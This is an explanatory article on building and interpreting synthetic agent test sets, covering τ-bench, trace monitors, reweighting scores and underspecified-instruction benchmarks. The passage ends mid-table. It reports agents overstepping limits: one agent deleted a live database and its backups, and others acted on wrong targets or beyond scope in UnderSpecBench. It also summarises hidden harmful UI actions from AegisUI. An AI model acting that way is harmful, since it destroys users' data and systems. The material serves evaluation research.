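# Synthetic, deterministic test data for AI agents: what it leaves out and how to add it back

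## What a synthetic, deterministic agent test set is

A synthetic, deterministic test set for AI agents is a collection of invented cases whose inputs, tool results and correct answers stay the same on every run. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions outside the model that look up an order, search a website or issue a refund. A tool call is one request to such a function, with the values the agent passes to it (the arguments). A trace is the time-ordered record of a run, with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also calls a trace a "transcript" or "trajectory". It separates a task (a test with defined inputs and success criteria) from a trial (one attempt at the task) because a model's output varies from run to run.

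Companies that operate agents can record traces from real use. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) describes one way to do this with OpenTelemetry, a standard for following a request through distributed software. OpenTelemetry stores every agent step, tool call and model call as a "span" linked to the step that triggered it. A synthetic trace has the same form, but a program or a language model writes it.

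The example record below shows a shop's agent handling a product return. It simplifies a task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The identifiers and the price come from the original task, and the steps in between follow the *τ-bench* shop's policy.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Mei Davis, zip code 80217, wants to return a water bottle |
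| Tool call 1 | `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, with her name and zip code. Result: `mei_davis_8935` |
| Tool call 2 | `get_order_details`, with order `#W2890441`. Result: status "delivered"; a steel bottle, item `2366567022`, at $54.04, among other items |
| Confirmation | The agent lists the item, the refund and the credit card, and the customer agrees |
| Tool call 3 | `return_delivered_order_items`, with the order, the item and `credit_card_1061405`. Result: status "return requested" |
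| Final output | The agent reports a refund of $54.04 and an email with return instructions |
| Reference answer | Tool call 3 with exactly these arguments, and no other change to the database |

The last row is the reference answer, which is the tool calls, final state or output that a scorer compares with what the agent did. It is not part of the run itself.

### How a generator writes such a record

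*FABRIC* (Verma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline from the software company ServiceNow that turns a business domain and a use case into a complete record without human involvement. The pipeline consists of eight prompts to a language model. The model first lists plausible use cases for a domain such as contract management, then expands one into a paragraph about the agent's setting. From that paragraph it writes a list of functions, each with a name, arguments, a return type and a comment. It then writes pseudocode for the agent's decisions, which may call only functions on the list. Next it derives further scenarios that the same functions could serve, and for one of these it writes the user's utterance, a set of function inputs and outputs, a summary of the flow and the outcome. The seventh prompt turns each function into a formal specification of its arguments, their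 types and which are mandatory. The eighth lays out the calls as a numbered execution trace and marks those the agent can make in parallel. For the water bottle, the same procedure would start from "retail customer service" and "product returns" and produce something close to the table above.

Every step has a prescribed output format, so a program can reject output that doesn't fit. A function may return only text, a true/false value, a list, a dictionary or nothing. The user scenario must be valid JSON. The execution trace must list inputs and outputs in the same order as their functions. A companion pipeline, which splits traces into single calls, applies stricter checks. The function name must match the reference, every required argument must be present and have the right type, and no invented fields may appear. A language model then grades the remaining pairs of utterance and call for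 clarity and naturalness.

In the paper's sample record, a user asks why procurement contract CT-9876 has waited four days for approval. In seven steps and eight calls, the agent retrieves the draft and then its clauses, looks up California legal requirements and company policy in parallel, finds that a procurement manager may not sign a contract above $500,000, and escalates. The record is tidy but inconsistent in places. The pseudocode passes two arguments to the function that generates the compliance summary, but the function's specification has only one. The flow summary mentions notifications to legal staff, but the trace never calls the function that alerts them. The compliance report lists a missing arbitration clause, although no step calls the function that checks clauses.

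Neither format checks nor execution will find faults like these, because the model writes both the calls and their results, and nothing is actually run. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the assumed dependencies between tools can lead to a wrong reference answer. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) describes the same trade-off for agent traces in general. Running an agent against real systems produces authentic traces but costs a lot in tool fees and engineering, while simulating those systems with a model costs little, but the model may hallucinate much of what it reports.

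### What stays the same from run to run

The user's words, the tools' replies and the reference answer in a test case can all be constant. With constant words, Mei Davis asks for her return in the same sentence every time. With constant replies, order `#W2890441` always comes back as delivered. A constant reference answer is correct only while the business rule behind it holds. Microsoft's *Design synthetic test datasets for multi-agent evaluation*, a training page for developers, describes a chocolate shop that extends its return window from 30 to 45 days. Eight of the shop's test cases still assume 30 days, and until someone corrects them, they would fail an agent that applies the new policy.

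All three parts of a static trace are fixed text. Nothing in it can respond, so it suits testing a monitor or anything else that reads traces, or a model that has to supply the next call. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a system for finding the document or prompt that caused an agent's mistake, uses 75 such traces. Their tool outputs are exact copies of passages from 23 source files with planted faults, so a program can check every output against its source, which is more than the contract record allows.

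A live simulated environment is software that responds to the agent's actions. The request is fixed, and the same tool calls in the same state return the same replies. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) has ten imitation web applications, including an email client and a stock-trading site, and 100 tasks that consist largely of waiting, such as watching a share price and telling the user when it reaches $500. A server plays back a script of events, and for tasks that require an action, a database query at the end checks whether the agent left the application in the right state. Because the script is known in advance, the researchers could also use a program to confirm that a watching task fails if the agent reports before the event and passes if it reports afterwards. What the agent sees varies more than the script does, because events arrive at set times and a slow agent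 loads the page later than a fast one.

For conversational tasks, developers add a simulated user, a language model that plays the person talking to the agent. The simulated user's words differ between runs, but the tools and the reference answer stay the same, so the test set is only partly deterministic. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, combines a simulated customer with deterministic data and executable tools. How closely a simulated customer resembles a real one has to be measured separately.

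### The design of τ-bench

τ-bench is the best-known test with a simulated user, and its parts are easy to take apart. In the retail half, the database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the data. A written policy tells the agent what it may do. Some of its rules are also in the tools' code, so that a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error; others depend on the agent alone. There are 115 retail tasks, and 50 more for an airline.

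A tool call *a* takes the database from state *s* to a new state *s′* and returns a reply *o*. This step, (*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *o*), is an ordinary Python function and always gives the same result for the same state and call. The customer's side has a step of the same form, except that the next message is sampled from a language model, so the wording varies each time. That model receives an instruction hidden from the agent and has no access to the agent's tool calls.

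In her full instruction, which the table shortens, Mei Davis wants to return the bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop permits one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to be told both amounts. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the return is the only correct outcome. The score is the product *r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>, where each factor is 0 or 1. *r*<sub>action</sub> is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct return produces, and *r*<sub>output</sub> is 1 if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look up anything along the way, and the conversation may take any course.

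Each task needs one right outcome, and Yao and colleagues worked toward this by hand. If an instruction omits the payment method, the simulated customer can choose a different one each time, which changes the final database. So they wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trace, removed any ambiguity and repeated this until they found none left, running each retail task more than 40 times. Even then, 4 of the 40 failed runs they examined failed because of a typo or ambiguity in the instruction, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) mentions later audits that found more faults in tasks and scoring. The agent still has to draw the details out of the customer, but removing ambiguity also excludes customers who have not decided what they want, an omission that no audit would list as a fault.

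Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy contributes by removing it from the prompt of GPT-4o, their strongest agent at the time. Success fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. Common sense evidently covers most of the retail rules, so a good retail score is weak evidence that an agent reads its policy.

Benchmarks published since 2024 still use this design. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor, divides the user's instruction into intent, specific directions and known or unknown information. It separately checks the database, the information conveyed and the required actions. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, the model GLM-5.2 completed 81.6% of retail, 89.3% of airline and 98.2% of telecom tasks.

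### Structural audit

An agent could return the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm, even though the policy requires an explicit yes. The database would still end in the right state, and the run would score 1 if the two sums appeared. Yao and colleagues use this case to explain why a score of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient.

A structural audit can catch it. Here that means checking a trace's form: whether the arguments are valid, the steps are in the correct order, the actions are permitted and the record is complete. For the return, a program would verify that the order number exists, that identification and confirmation come before the return, that the refund goes to a permitted payment method, and that every call has a recorded result.

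A simple format check misses actions taken in the wrong order. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a refund in which the agent looks up order 4821, checks the return policy and then tries to pay out 127. The call is well formed, but a monitor that keeps a list of the facts established so far blocks it, because a refund requires the return status "received" and this order's status is "not_shipped". The agent then has to change its plan and request confirmation of the return.

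*Auditable Agents* (2026) uses "auditability" more broadly, to mean the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, check it against policy and attribute responsibility. A structural audit helps with the first two but doesn't check whether the customer got what she wanted, so a return of the wrong item passes if it was properly confirmed and recorded.

### Why developers use invented data

Microsoft's first reason for using synthetic data is privacy, since real customer conversations contain personal information and regulations restrict how a company may store and share them. *TRACE* cites commercial confidentiality, because its system came out of a production deployment whose data the developers could not disclose. Maldaner and colleagues generated every photo and name in their websites, so they could release everything. These reasons are strongest when others will use the test set, and weaker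 when a company tests on its own logs with proper access controls.

Synthetic test sets can also provide exact labels. Scoring a system that locates the origin of an error requires knowing the step where the error entered. *TRACE* points out that production logs don't record this and that labelling by hand is expensive and subjective. If the error is planted, its location is already known. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses this approach with 120 bundles of audit documents, 20 of them clean and 100 with exactly one inserted error, whose presence independent checkers confirmed. But planted errors may also be easy to detect. On the traces in *TRACE*, a detector with a detailed taxonomy of user dissatisfaction and a bare prompt asking whether the user was dissatisfied both scored a perfect 1.0. The paper attributes this to the ability of modern models. It seems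 at least as likely that the invented users complained too plainly for the test to separate the two methods.

Maldaner and colleagues observe that nobody can pause or replay Instagram, which makes tests on it hard to repeat, and that test traffic could burden a live site or breach its terms of service. A repeatable test let them compare two waiting tools fairly. In tasks stretched to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 of 100 at a median cost of $0.48 with a tool that waits for a stated condition, against 56 at $4.65 with a tool that sleeps for a set time. Both versions faced the same script, so differences in site activity don't explain the gap.

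The same script also controls timing, so an email can arrive at minute 12 of every run. The researchers say these timings are artificial, with target events placed at random and the others chosen by a language model, and they suggest sampling realistic ones from live systems. Synthetic data also gives control over rare cases, but a generator covers only what its author thought to list. Microsoft multiplies 20 scenarios by five levels of complexity, two types of customer and two adversarial conditions to reach 400 cases. Its sample code for returns combines three products, three complaints and three order ages (5, 15 and 35 days) under a rule that allows refunds up to day 30. None of the 27 cases falls on day 30 or 31, the days that would reveal whether an agent misreads the limit.

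## Deciding what such a test set can show

A score on a synthetic test set describes how an agent behaved on invented cases. People usually want to use it to justify an action, such as releasing a new version or promising customers that their returns will go through. Each use depends on a claim, which should be stated before the data is created. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, introduces draft guidance that begins with defining the objective and choosing benchmarks. The notice also states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

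### Matching a claim to the data

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, sets out a procedure for deciding what a test can show. The evaluator describes what the test measured and what the claim covers in the same five terms: the object (which system), the population (which cases), the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where the two descriptions differ, the evaluator must either find separate evidence that the result still holds despite the difference or narrow the claim until the descriptions match. The evaluator then records the claim as supported, as defeated by particular evidence, or as unresolved because evidence is missing or imprecise.

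An agent's score on test returns may not transfer to a shop's real returns, even though both go by the same name. Reynolds draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that any set of observations fits several generalisations that disagree about the next case. Suppose an agent passes 400 invented returns. Its record fits "handles returns", but it fits "handles returns when the customer gives an order number" and "handles returns from customers who write like a language model" equally well. These descriptions imply different results when a customer writes only that the thing she bought last month leaks. Another 4,000 cases from the same generator would fit all three descriptions too, so they would reduce the margin of error without supporting a broader claim.

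An evaluator also can't close the gap by combining the results of two sound studies. A shop might know that its agent rarely issues a wrong refund on invented cases, and that its staff catch most wrong refunds in a sample of old files. It can expect few wrong refunds for customers only if the agent's mistakes resemble the ones in those files. The evaluator also needs to check that the outcome measured matches the claim being made. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that agent evaluations systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them, because they measure the wrong dimensions.

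### What a deterministic set can establish

Results from a deterministic test set are most conclusive when a program can check a trace against the whole standard, or when the claim is about the set itself.

| Claim | How a program checks it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | Compares each call with the tool's specification: name, required arguments, types | Whether the call was the right one |
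| Grounded arguments | Looks for each identifier and amount in the user's messages or earlier tool results | Whether the value came from the right record |
| Correct order of steps | Confirms, for example, that the customer's yes precedes the refund | Whether the step served the customer's purpose |
| Compliance with written rules | Evaluates each rule on cases at and around its limits | Unwritten rules, and rules that have since changed |
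| No regression between versions | Runs both versions on the same cases and compares results | Changes outside those cases |
| A diagnostic tool finds a planted fault | Compares the tool's answer with the known location | Faults that arise on their own |

Schema validity is the easiest of these claims to check, and the weakest. In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) studied agents that build screens by sending a structured description of buttons and forms. A button labelled "View invoice" can carry a hidden action that deletes the account, and the description still passes every schema check. They generated 3,000 harmless descriptions and altered others to make 1,000 harmful ones, recording each changed component. Their best detector, trained on labelled examples, recognised every case where the attacker had flooded the layout with extra components, but did worst when the attacker had changed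 only a label and the action behind it.

Fixed test data is best suited to regression testing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates regression tests, which an agent should pass almost every time, from capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate. Once an agent masters a capability test, its developers can keep the test as a regression test. Since the cases don't change, a fall in the pass rate from 98% to 91% can't come from harder cases, although it may be chance variation between runs. Such a set is useful to a team that releases weekly, but it doesn't measure how often real customers succeed.

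### Testing diagnosis with planted faults

*TRACE*, a paper from Amazon researchers, plants faults in the material an agent reads: outdated procedures, stale or missing knowledge-base entries, wrong tool descriptions, gaps in the system prompt, and searches that fail to match "guard" with "security". In its example, a clerk asks an agent to validate a $45,000 consulting invoice. The written procedure requires a procurement review only above $50,000, but the company has lowered the limit to $25,000. Every tool call succeeds, and the agent recommends the ordinary approval route. The clerk later returns with an audit finding that quotes the new limit. A language model then reads the trace backwards from the final answer to find the step where the error entered, and a further stage opens the files and recommends a correction.

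On the 60 traces with planted causes, the system identified the right step in 72.7% of cases, with a 95% interval from 59% to 85%. It identified both the right file and the right kind of edit in 82%. It found the right step in four of ten long traces, while a method that judged each step separately found it in two, so the paper's claim of doubled accuracy is based on a difference of two traces.

An exact answer key doesn't prevent bookkeeping errors, and some of these numbers don't fit the stated design. No whole number of traces out of 60 gives 72.7%: 43 would be 71.7% and 44 would be 73.3%. The paper also says that, for knowledge-base faults, opening the files raised accuracy in choosing between creating and updating an entry from 33% to 83%. The set contains 23 such faults, so at 33% about 15 choices would be wrong, limiting accuracy over all 60 traces to about 75%. But the paper reports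 90% for the version that opened no files.

The paper concludes that mining past traces could diagnose and correct over 80% of failures that originate in an agent's context. Reynolds's five terms show how far this conclusion goes beyond the experiment.

| Term | What *TRACE* measured | What the conclusion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A diagnostic system reading finished traces | The same system attached to a company's logs and files |
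| Population | 60 invented conversations, each with one labelled root cause | All context failures in real use |
| Conditions | Six fault types in a set of 23 files; the user signals that something is wrong | Unlisted faults, several at once, and users who leave without complaining |
| Outcome | The recommendation names the right file and edit | The corrected agent stops making the mistake |
| Period | One fixed collection | Documents that keep changing |

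The outcome is the most serious mismatch, because the "fix effectiveness" score doesn't involve applying a fix and running the agent again. The researchers acknowledge that their six fault types are only a sample, and they warn in their prompt that a trace cannot directly reveal a source the agent never opened. The results support a narrower but still useful claim that the system usually finds the cause in short, tidy traces with one known cause, and is less accurate on long ones.

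*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* shows what testers can learn from planted errors that a tool fails to find. Each of its 120 audit bundles holds ten files from a fictional manufacturer, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. The 100 errors cover five types, such as wrong totals and impossible date sequences, at four levels of difficulty, with five bundles for each combination. The researchers ran the agent on 100 companies both with and without an error, and on 20 more without one, for 220 runs in total. The agent had two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the part that should compare documents received nothing to compare.

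The monitors, which read the agent's logs, produced 10,453 findings. The researchers had expected variation in these findings to separate runs with errors from clean ones, but the findings looked the same for both. Treating every document as an invoice produced so many identical warnings that the planted errors had no visible effect on the findings. Only data with known errors could have shown this. The agent reported no problem in any document, so a scorer that checked only whether the agent had flagged an error would have marked all 120 clean runs as correct and given a broken agent a score of 55%.

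The simulated environment also introduced a fault. Hidden files from a Mac raised the declared number of documents from 10 to 20, so one monitor reported missing documents in every run. These reports account for 220 of the 243 findings that the study classed as critical. The study attributes them to a simulator artefact in a footnote, but its discussion still presents the alarm as a correct diagnosis of the agent.

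The researchers tested only one audit procedure and one agent. They expect a defect to mask errors completely only if it affects every document alike. A defect that cut off long documents, for example, would leave errors in short ones detectable. They think their way of classifying monitors carries over to similar document workflows, but not the frequencies they measured.

### From a test score to a deployment rate

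Divide real requests into conditions that don't overlap, such as complete requests, requests with a missing detail, and requests that arrive while a tool is down. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of real requests in condition *c*, and *s*(*c*) the agent's success rate there. Its success in deployment is then

*R* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c*) × *s*(*c*).

A test score weights each condition by the number of cases the test's author gives it, and those weights may not match real use. If half the test cases are simple returns and half are complicated, an agent that succeeds on 95% of the simple ones and 60% of the complicated ones scores 77.5%. If 90% of the shop's actual returns are simple, the same agent would succeed on 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% of them. An agent with the opposite strengths would also score 77.5% on the test, but would succeed on only 63.5% of the shop's returns. An evaluator who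 has only the average cannot tell the two agents apart. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results case by case, and reweighting is one reason to publish them that way.

The weights can change the verdict on a detector. Uddin and Hajira's best detector caught 148 of 200 harmful screens and raised three false alarms on 600 harmless ones, so 98% of its alarms were right. But a quarter of the test screens were harmful, a share the researchers chose. If one screen in 1,000 were harmful in real use and both error rates stayed the same, only about 13% of the alarms would be right.

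Reweighting works only if the success rate within each condition is the same in the test as in real use, and the test contains every condition that matters. An invented "complete request", for example, has to be about as hard as a real one. If a condition is missing from the test, there is no measured success rate to reweight. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), which evaluates language models from records of their use, assumes that the experiment and the target have the same mix of contexts, and leaves reweighting for a different mix to separate arguments.

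Suppose that 70% of real requests are clear, that the test contains only clear requests, and that the agent succeeds on 90% of them. Clear requests then contribute 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percentage points to the overall success rate. The other 30% of requests add between 0 points, if the agent fails on all of them, and 30 points, if it succeeds on all of them, so the overall rate is between 63% and 93%. This range can't be narrowed without a further assumption, because both extremes are consistent with everything observed. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) uses the same construction to compare policies for choosing tools. It splits the total into a part that the data support and a part they don't, then gives the unsupported part the lowest and the highest possible outcome.

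Adding clear requests to the test set makes the 90% more precise but doesn't narrow the interval. If that figure came from 200 cases, its own margin of about four points would widen the interval to roughly 60% to 96%. Statistical models published by NIST often estimate such margins more precisely, but they can't show how the agent performs under the missing conditions. A stated assumption can narrow the interval. If the evaluator assumes that the agent does no better on unclear requests than on clear ones, the upper limit falls from 93% to 90%. Most of the gap remains, and only tests on unclear requests can close it.

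Untested requests also make it harder to compare versions. Suppose 70% of requests are clear, the test set covers only those, and version A succeeds on 90% of them while version B succeeds on 80%. The clear requests give A a lead of seven percentage points overall, but the untested requests could add up to 30 points to that lead or subtract up to 30. The true difference is between −23 and +37 points, so A may be the worse version in use. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking* derives the exception, which is when both versions do the same thing in the untested cases. If both hand every unclear request to a human clerk, for example, those requests don't affect the difference, and A's lead is exactly seven points.

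A shop can sometimes decide whether to launch even when the bounds are wide. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends asking whether the same action is justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. A shop that needs only 50% success can launch, while one that needs 98% should not. If the shop needs 80%, the bounds don't settle the decision, and it should test the other 30% of requests before arguing about the score.

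### When several responses are acceptable

The success rates in these calculations also depend on the reference answer. Suppose an agent produces the reference outcome in 60% of runs and a different but equally acceptable outcome in 25%. An exact comparison records a 60% success rate, although the customer got what she needed in 85% of runs. Anthropic reports a similar case from τ²-bench. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and was marked as failing a booking task, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The airline might disagree, and a single reference answer can't represent both views.

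On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, the same model's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed several faults in the test and gave the model a less restrictive framework to work in. The original scorer had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. Because the changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the increase came from fixing the rigid scoring. But the increase shows that a mediocre score may be due mostly to the test setup rather than the agent.

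A single reference answer can also overstate an agent's ability. If a customer's order contains two bottles and she asks to return "the bottle", the test writer has to pick one as the correct answer. An agent that guesses the same one passes without asking her. In a static trace where the reference is the next tool call, an agent that asks her which bottle she means fails.

Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, and Anthropic likewise prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. A scorer that followed this advice literally would pass the unconfirmed refund that a structural audit catches. A workable compromise is to enforce an order only where a written rule requires it, and to accept any final state that meets the stated requirements. For a return, the scorer would check that the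 customer confirmed before the refund and that the payment method was permitted, but the agent could do the lookups in any order.

### Isolating a cause or predicting a rate

Researchers who build controlled tests can fairly answer much of this by saying that they want to find out what causes a failure, and that a realistic mixture of conditions would get in the way. Uddin and Hajira acknowledge this tradeoff. Their generator gives them exact labels, the same data from the same random seed, and control over which attacks appear, but they give up "ecological validity", or resemblance to real use, where agents have a larger vocabulary of components and attackers adapt. They call their results a controlled baseline, "not a deployment guarantee", because they are aware of intrusion detectors that did well on benchmarks and then performed poorly in use.

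*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) is a good example of the approach. The researchers ran the same tasks under different arrangements of access to the knowledge an agent needs, with four models and three repetitions each. A single process ran each task under every arrangement in turn, rotating the order so that changes in the model service over time would not favour one arrangement. The researchers state that their tasks are not a random sample of τ-bench's retail tasks and that the study does not estimate how that benchmark behaves. Differences between the arrangements can still be informative because the task and the model stay the same.

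The reply holds if the compared runs differ in only one respect and the claim is limited to the conditions tested. Applying the effect to deployment requires another assumption, as the earlier sum shows. If *d*(*c*) is the change in success that an intervention causes in condition *c*, its overall effect is Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c*) × *d*(*c*). If the change is the same in every condition, the weights don't matter and the laboratory figure also applies in deployment. If it varies, the overall effect depends on the mix of conditions, and an untested condition leaves that effect undetermined, as it does the success rate. Reynolds points to the theory of causal transportability, which provides methods for determining whether an effect measured in one setting can be calculated for another, given explicit assumptions about how the two differ.

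The audit bundles show how badly the assumption of equal effects can fail. Planting an error had no visible effect on the monitors' findings, but only because a broken extractor was already flooding the logs. The researchers expect the same monitors to become useful for detecting errors once the extractor is repaired, but they have not tested this. The zero effect therefore came from the combination of monitor and agent, and would be a poor reason to discard the monitor.

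The wording of a result often shows whether it is a claim about a cause or a prediction of a rate. A deterministic set can support the causal claim "The new prompt raises success by five points on complete requests." Predicting that "Customers will see five more successes in every hundred requests" requires the shares *p*(*c*) and a measurement in each condition.

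## Testing incomplete instructions and changing goals

τ-bench removed ambiguity from its tasks, but real customers leave things out. An underspecified instruction omits information the agent needs to choose the right action. The shop's deployment calculation lacked the success rate on such instructions. Test developers usually measure this rate by removing information from a clear task whose correct outcome they already know.

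Many ways of removing details from an instruction produce useless tests. Suppose a customer, Mei Davis, asks to return "the bottle" from an order containing one steel bottle and one plastic bottle. This is a useful test because only she can tell the agent which one she means. If the order held a single bottle, the agent could look up the missing detail. If her message were just "Bottle", nobody could tell what she wanted done. If it were "Return both bottles", an agent could return both and still fail because the test used the old reference answer.

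### Removing information step by step

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that uses trial runs to catch such cases. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. The procedure starts from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software faults to repair; and MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents choose and use tools.

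A language model first splits a request into segments, the smallest removable pieces of information, and sorts them into four types.

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example from *LHAW* | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or when it is finished | "Write the summary" | "Sort out my bottle" |
| Constraint | A limit, rule or method | "Book a reasonable flight" | "Exchange it for a cheap one" |
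| Input | Which file, record or system to use | "Use the latest dataset" | "Return the bottle", with two on the order |
| Context | Background needed to interpret the request | "Send the report to the team" | "Refund me the usual way" |

The model then scores each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 on two measures. Criticality estimates how badly the task fails if the agent uses a wrong value, and guessability estimates whether the agent could recover the right one. Criticality × (1 − guessability) ranks the segments for removal. An output file's name gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent couldn't guess the right one. An input file's name gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent may find it by listing the folder.

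Next, the model rewrites the request, either deleting the chosen segment or replacing it with vague words or a generic phrase. In one spreadsheet task, the user asks for header cells in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. In the deleted version, the user asks only for a change of background colour. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version asks for "an appropriate color". "A specific shade" implies that the user has one in mind, whereas "an appropriate color" leaves the choice to the agent, so an agent that picks any pleasant blue has arguably done what the user asked. Vague wording produced the most failures. With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, every attempt failed on 173 vague variants, compared with 146 deleted ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice when information is missing but tends to fill in a vague phrase with a confident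 assumption.

Finally, agents attempt each variant several times, and the researchers compare the end states. A variant is outcome-critical if no run succeeds, divergent if some succeed but the end states differ, and benign if the agent reliably fills the gap and succeeds. If all runs fail in the same way, a second model judges whether the agents completed the request as it now reads. If they did, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" is shortened to "find all users", the variant is a new task and the researchers discard it. The procedure generated 233 candidates from 13 office tasks, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The published set contains 285 variants from the three benchmarks, all made by deletion.

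The trials show that agents fail on a variant, but the removal may not be the reason. On the office tasks behind the outcome-critical variants, the five models completed only 45% to 63% of the original versions, even with three attempts at each, so some variants would have failed with nothing removed. For MCP-Atlas, the researchers kept only tasks that three of the models had already solved at least once in three attempts. These models' 100% baseline is therefore a result of the selection, and they would probably score lower on fresh runs of the original tasks. Running the original and the variant side by side, with the same agent and number of attempts, avoids both problems.

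The label also depends on the agent. Of 31 outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none without help, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. A team testing a different model should repeat the trials before relying on the published labels.

The best evidence that the missing information caused the failures comes from giving it back. Pu and colleagues added a tool with which the agent could question a simulated user, who revealed only the removed details. On the 50 outcome-critical variants from MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% without the tool and 70% with it. On the 20 benign variants it solved 90% and 100%, a difference of two tasks. (A task counts as solved here if one of three attempts succeeds, which is more generous than a customer with one attempt would be.)

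A person should still read the variants. In one, a payroll request lacks the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, and the agent is expected to ask what calculation to perform. But the request still mentions the attendance and salary files and specifies a spreadsheet with a column headed "Total Earnings", so most colleagues would do the calculation without asking.

### Acting on the wrong object

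An incomplete request matters most when the agent can do damage. In a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, an agent reportedly working on a staging environment (a copy used for testing) deleted the live database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for building UnderSpecBench, which tests agents on DevOps work, the routine operation of software systems. Its 69 task families include deleting stale branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts, and each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

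For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and made 31 others by substituting phrases. The instructions vary along three axes. Intent clarity has four levels, from a stated action to a vague one. Target certainty also has four, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. Blast radius, the extent of the possible damage, has two levels, one for a contained system and one for a shared or live system. This makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions per family and 2,208 in all. The environment and the correct action stay the same within each family, so any difference in results between versions comes from the wording.

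After each run, a program compares the system's state before and after and records whether the agent performed the intended action (*I*), whether it touched a wrong object (*W*), and whether it exceeded the necessary scope (*O*). A safe success requires *I* without *W* or *O*. If the user wanted to delete one old branch, deleting a colleague's branch counts as *W*, and deleting the right branch with a command that also removes others counts as *O*. A scorer that checked only whether the old branch was gone would pass the second run.

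Uncertainty about the target did the most harm. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. When the target was least certain, only 8.6% were, and the agent touched a wrong object in 75.1%. Agents acted only a little less often, in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%. Vague intent did less harm, lowering safe successes among acted runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. References to a shared or live system had almost no effect, with agents acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the others. Part of the reason may be that only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found it no more dangerous than before.

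The abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, it was 27.0% to 46.3%. In the results table, the rates for safe success, boundary violations and incomplete runs should add up to 100% by definition, but they add up to between 115% and 121%. The rate for incomplete runs seems to be the wrong one, because the other two add up to the action rates given elsewhere.

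DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8%) and excess scope (44.4%). It acted in 83% of runs and asked a question in 1.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, reached 21.4% safe success and crossed a boundary in 27.0% of runs, but asked a question in 44.5%. Ranking the two by safe success alone would reward readiness to act. It would also reward luck, since an agent that picks one of four matching branches will sometimes pick the right one.

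Whether a model asks depends partly on its harness, the program that supplies its context and carries out its tool calls. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness offers an explicit way to ask the user. They let every agent act without human confirmation, so their rates don't predict accidents in a company where someone approves each command.

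### Missing goals, context and constraints

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and systematically varied the harness. They adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and repairing software, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. "Context" here covers what Pu and colleagues call input. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if it completes the original task and complies with the original constraints.

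| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
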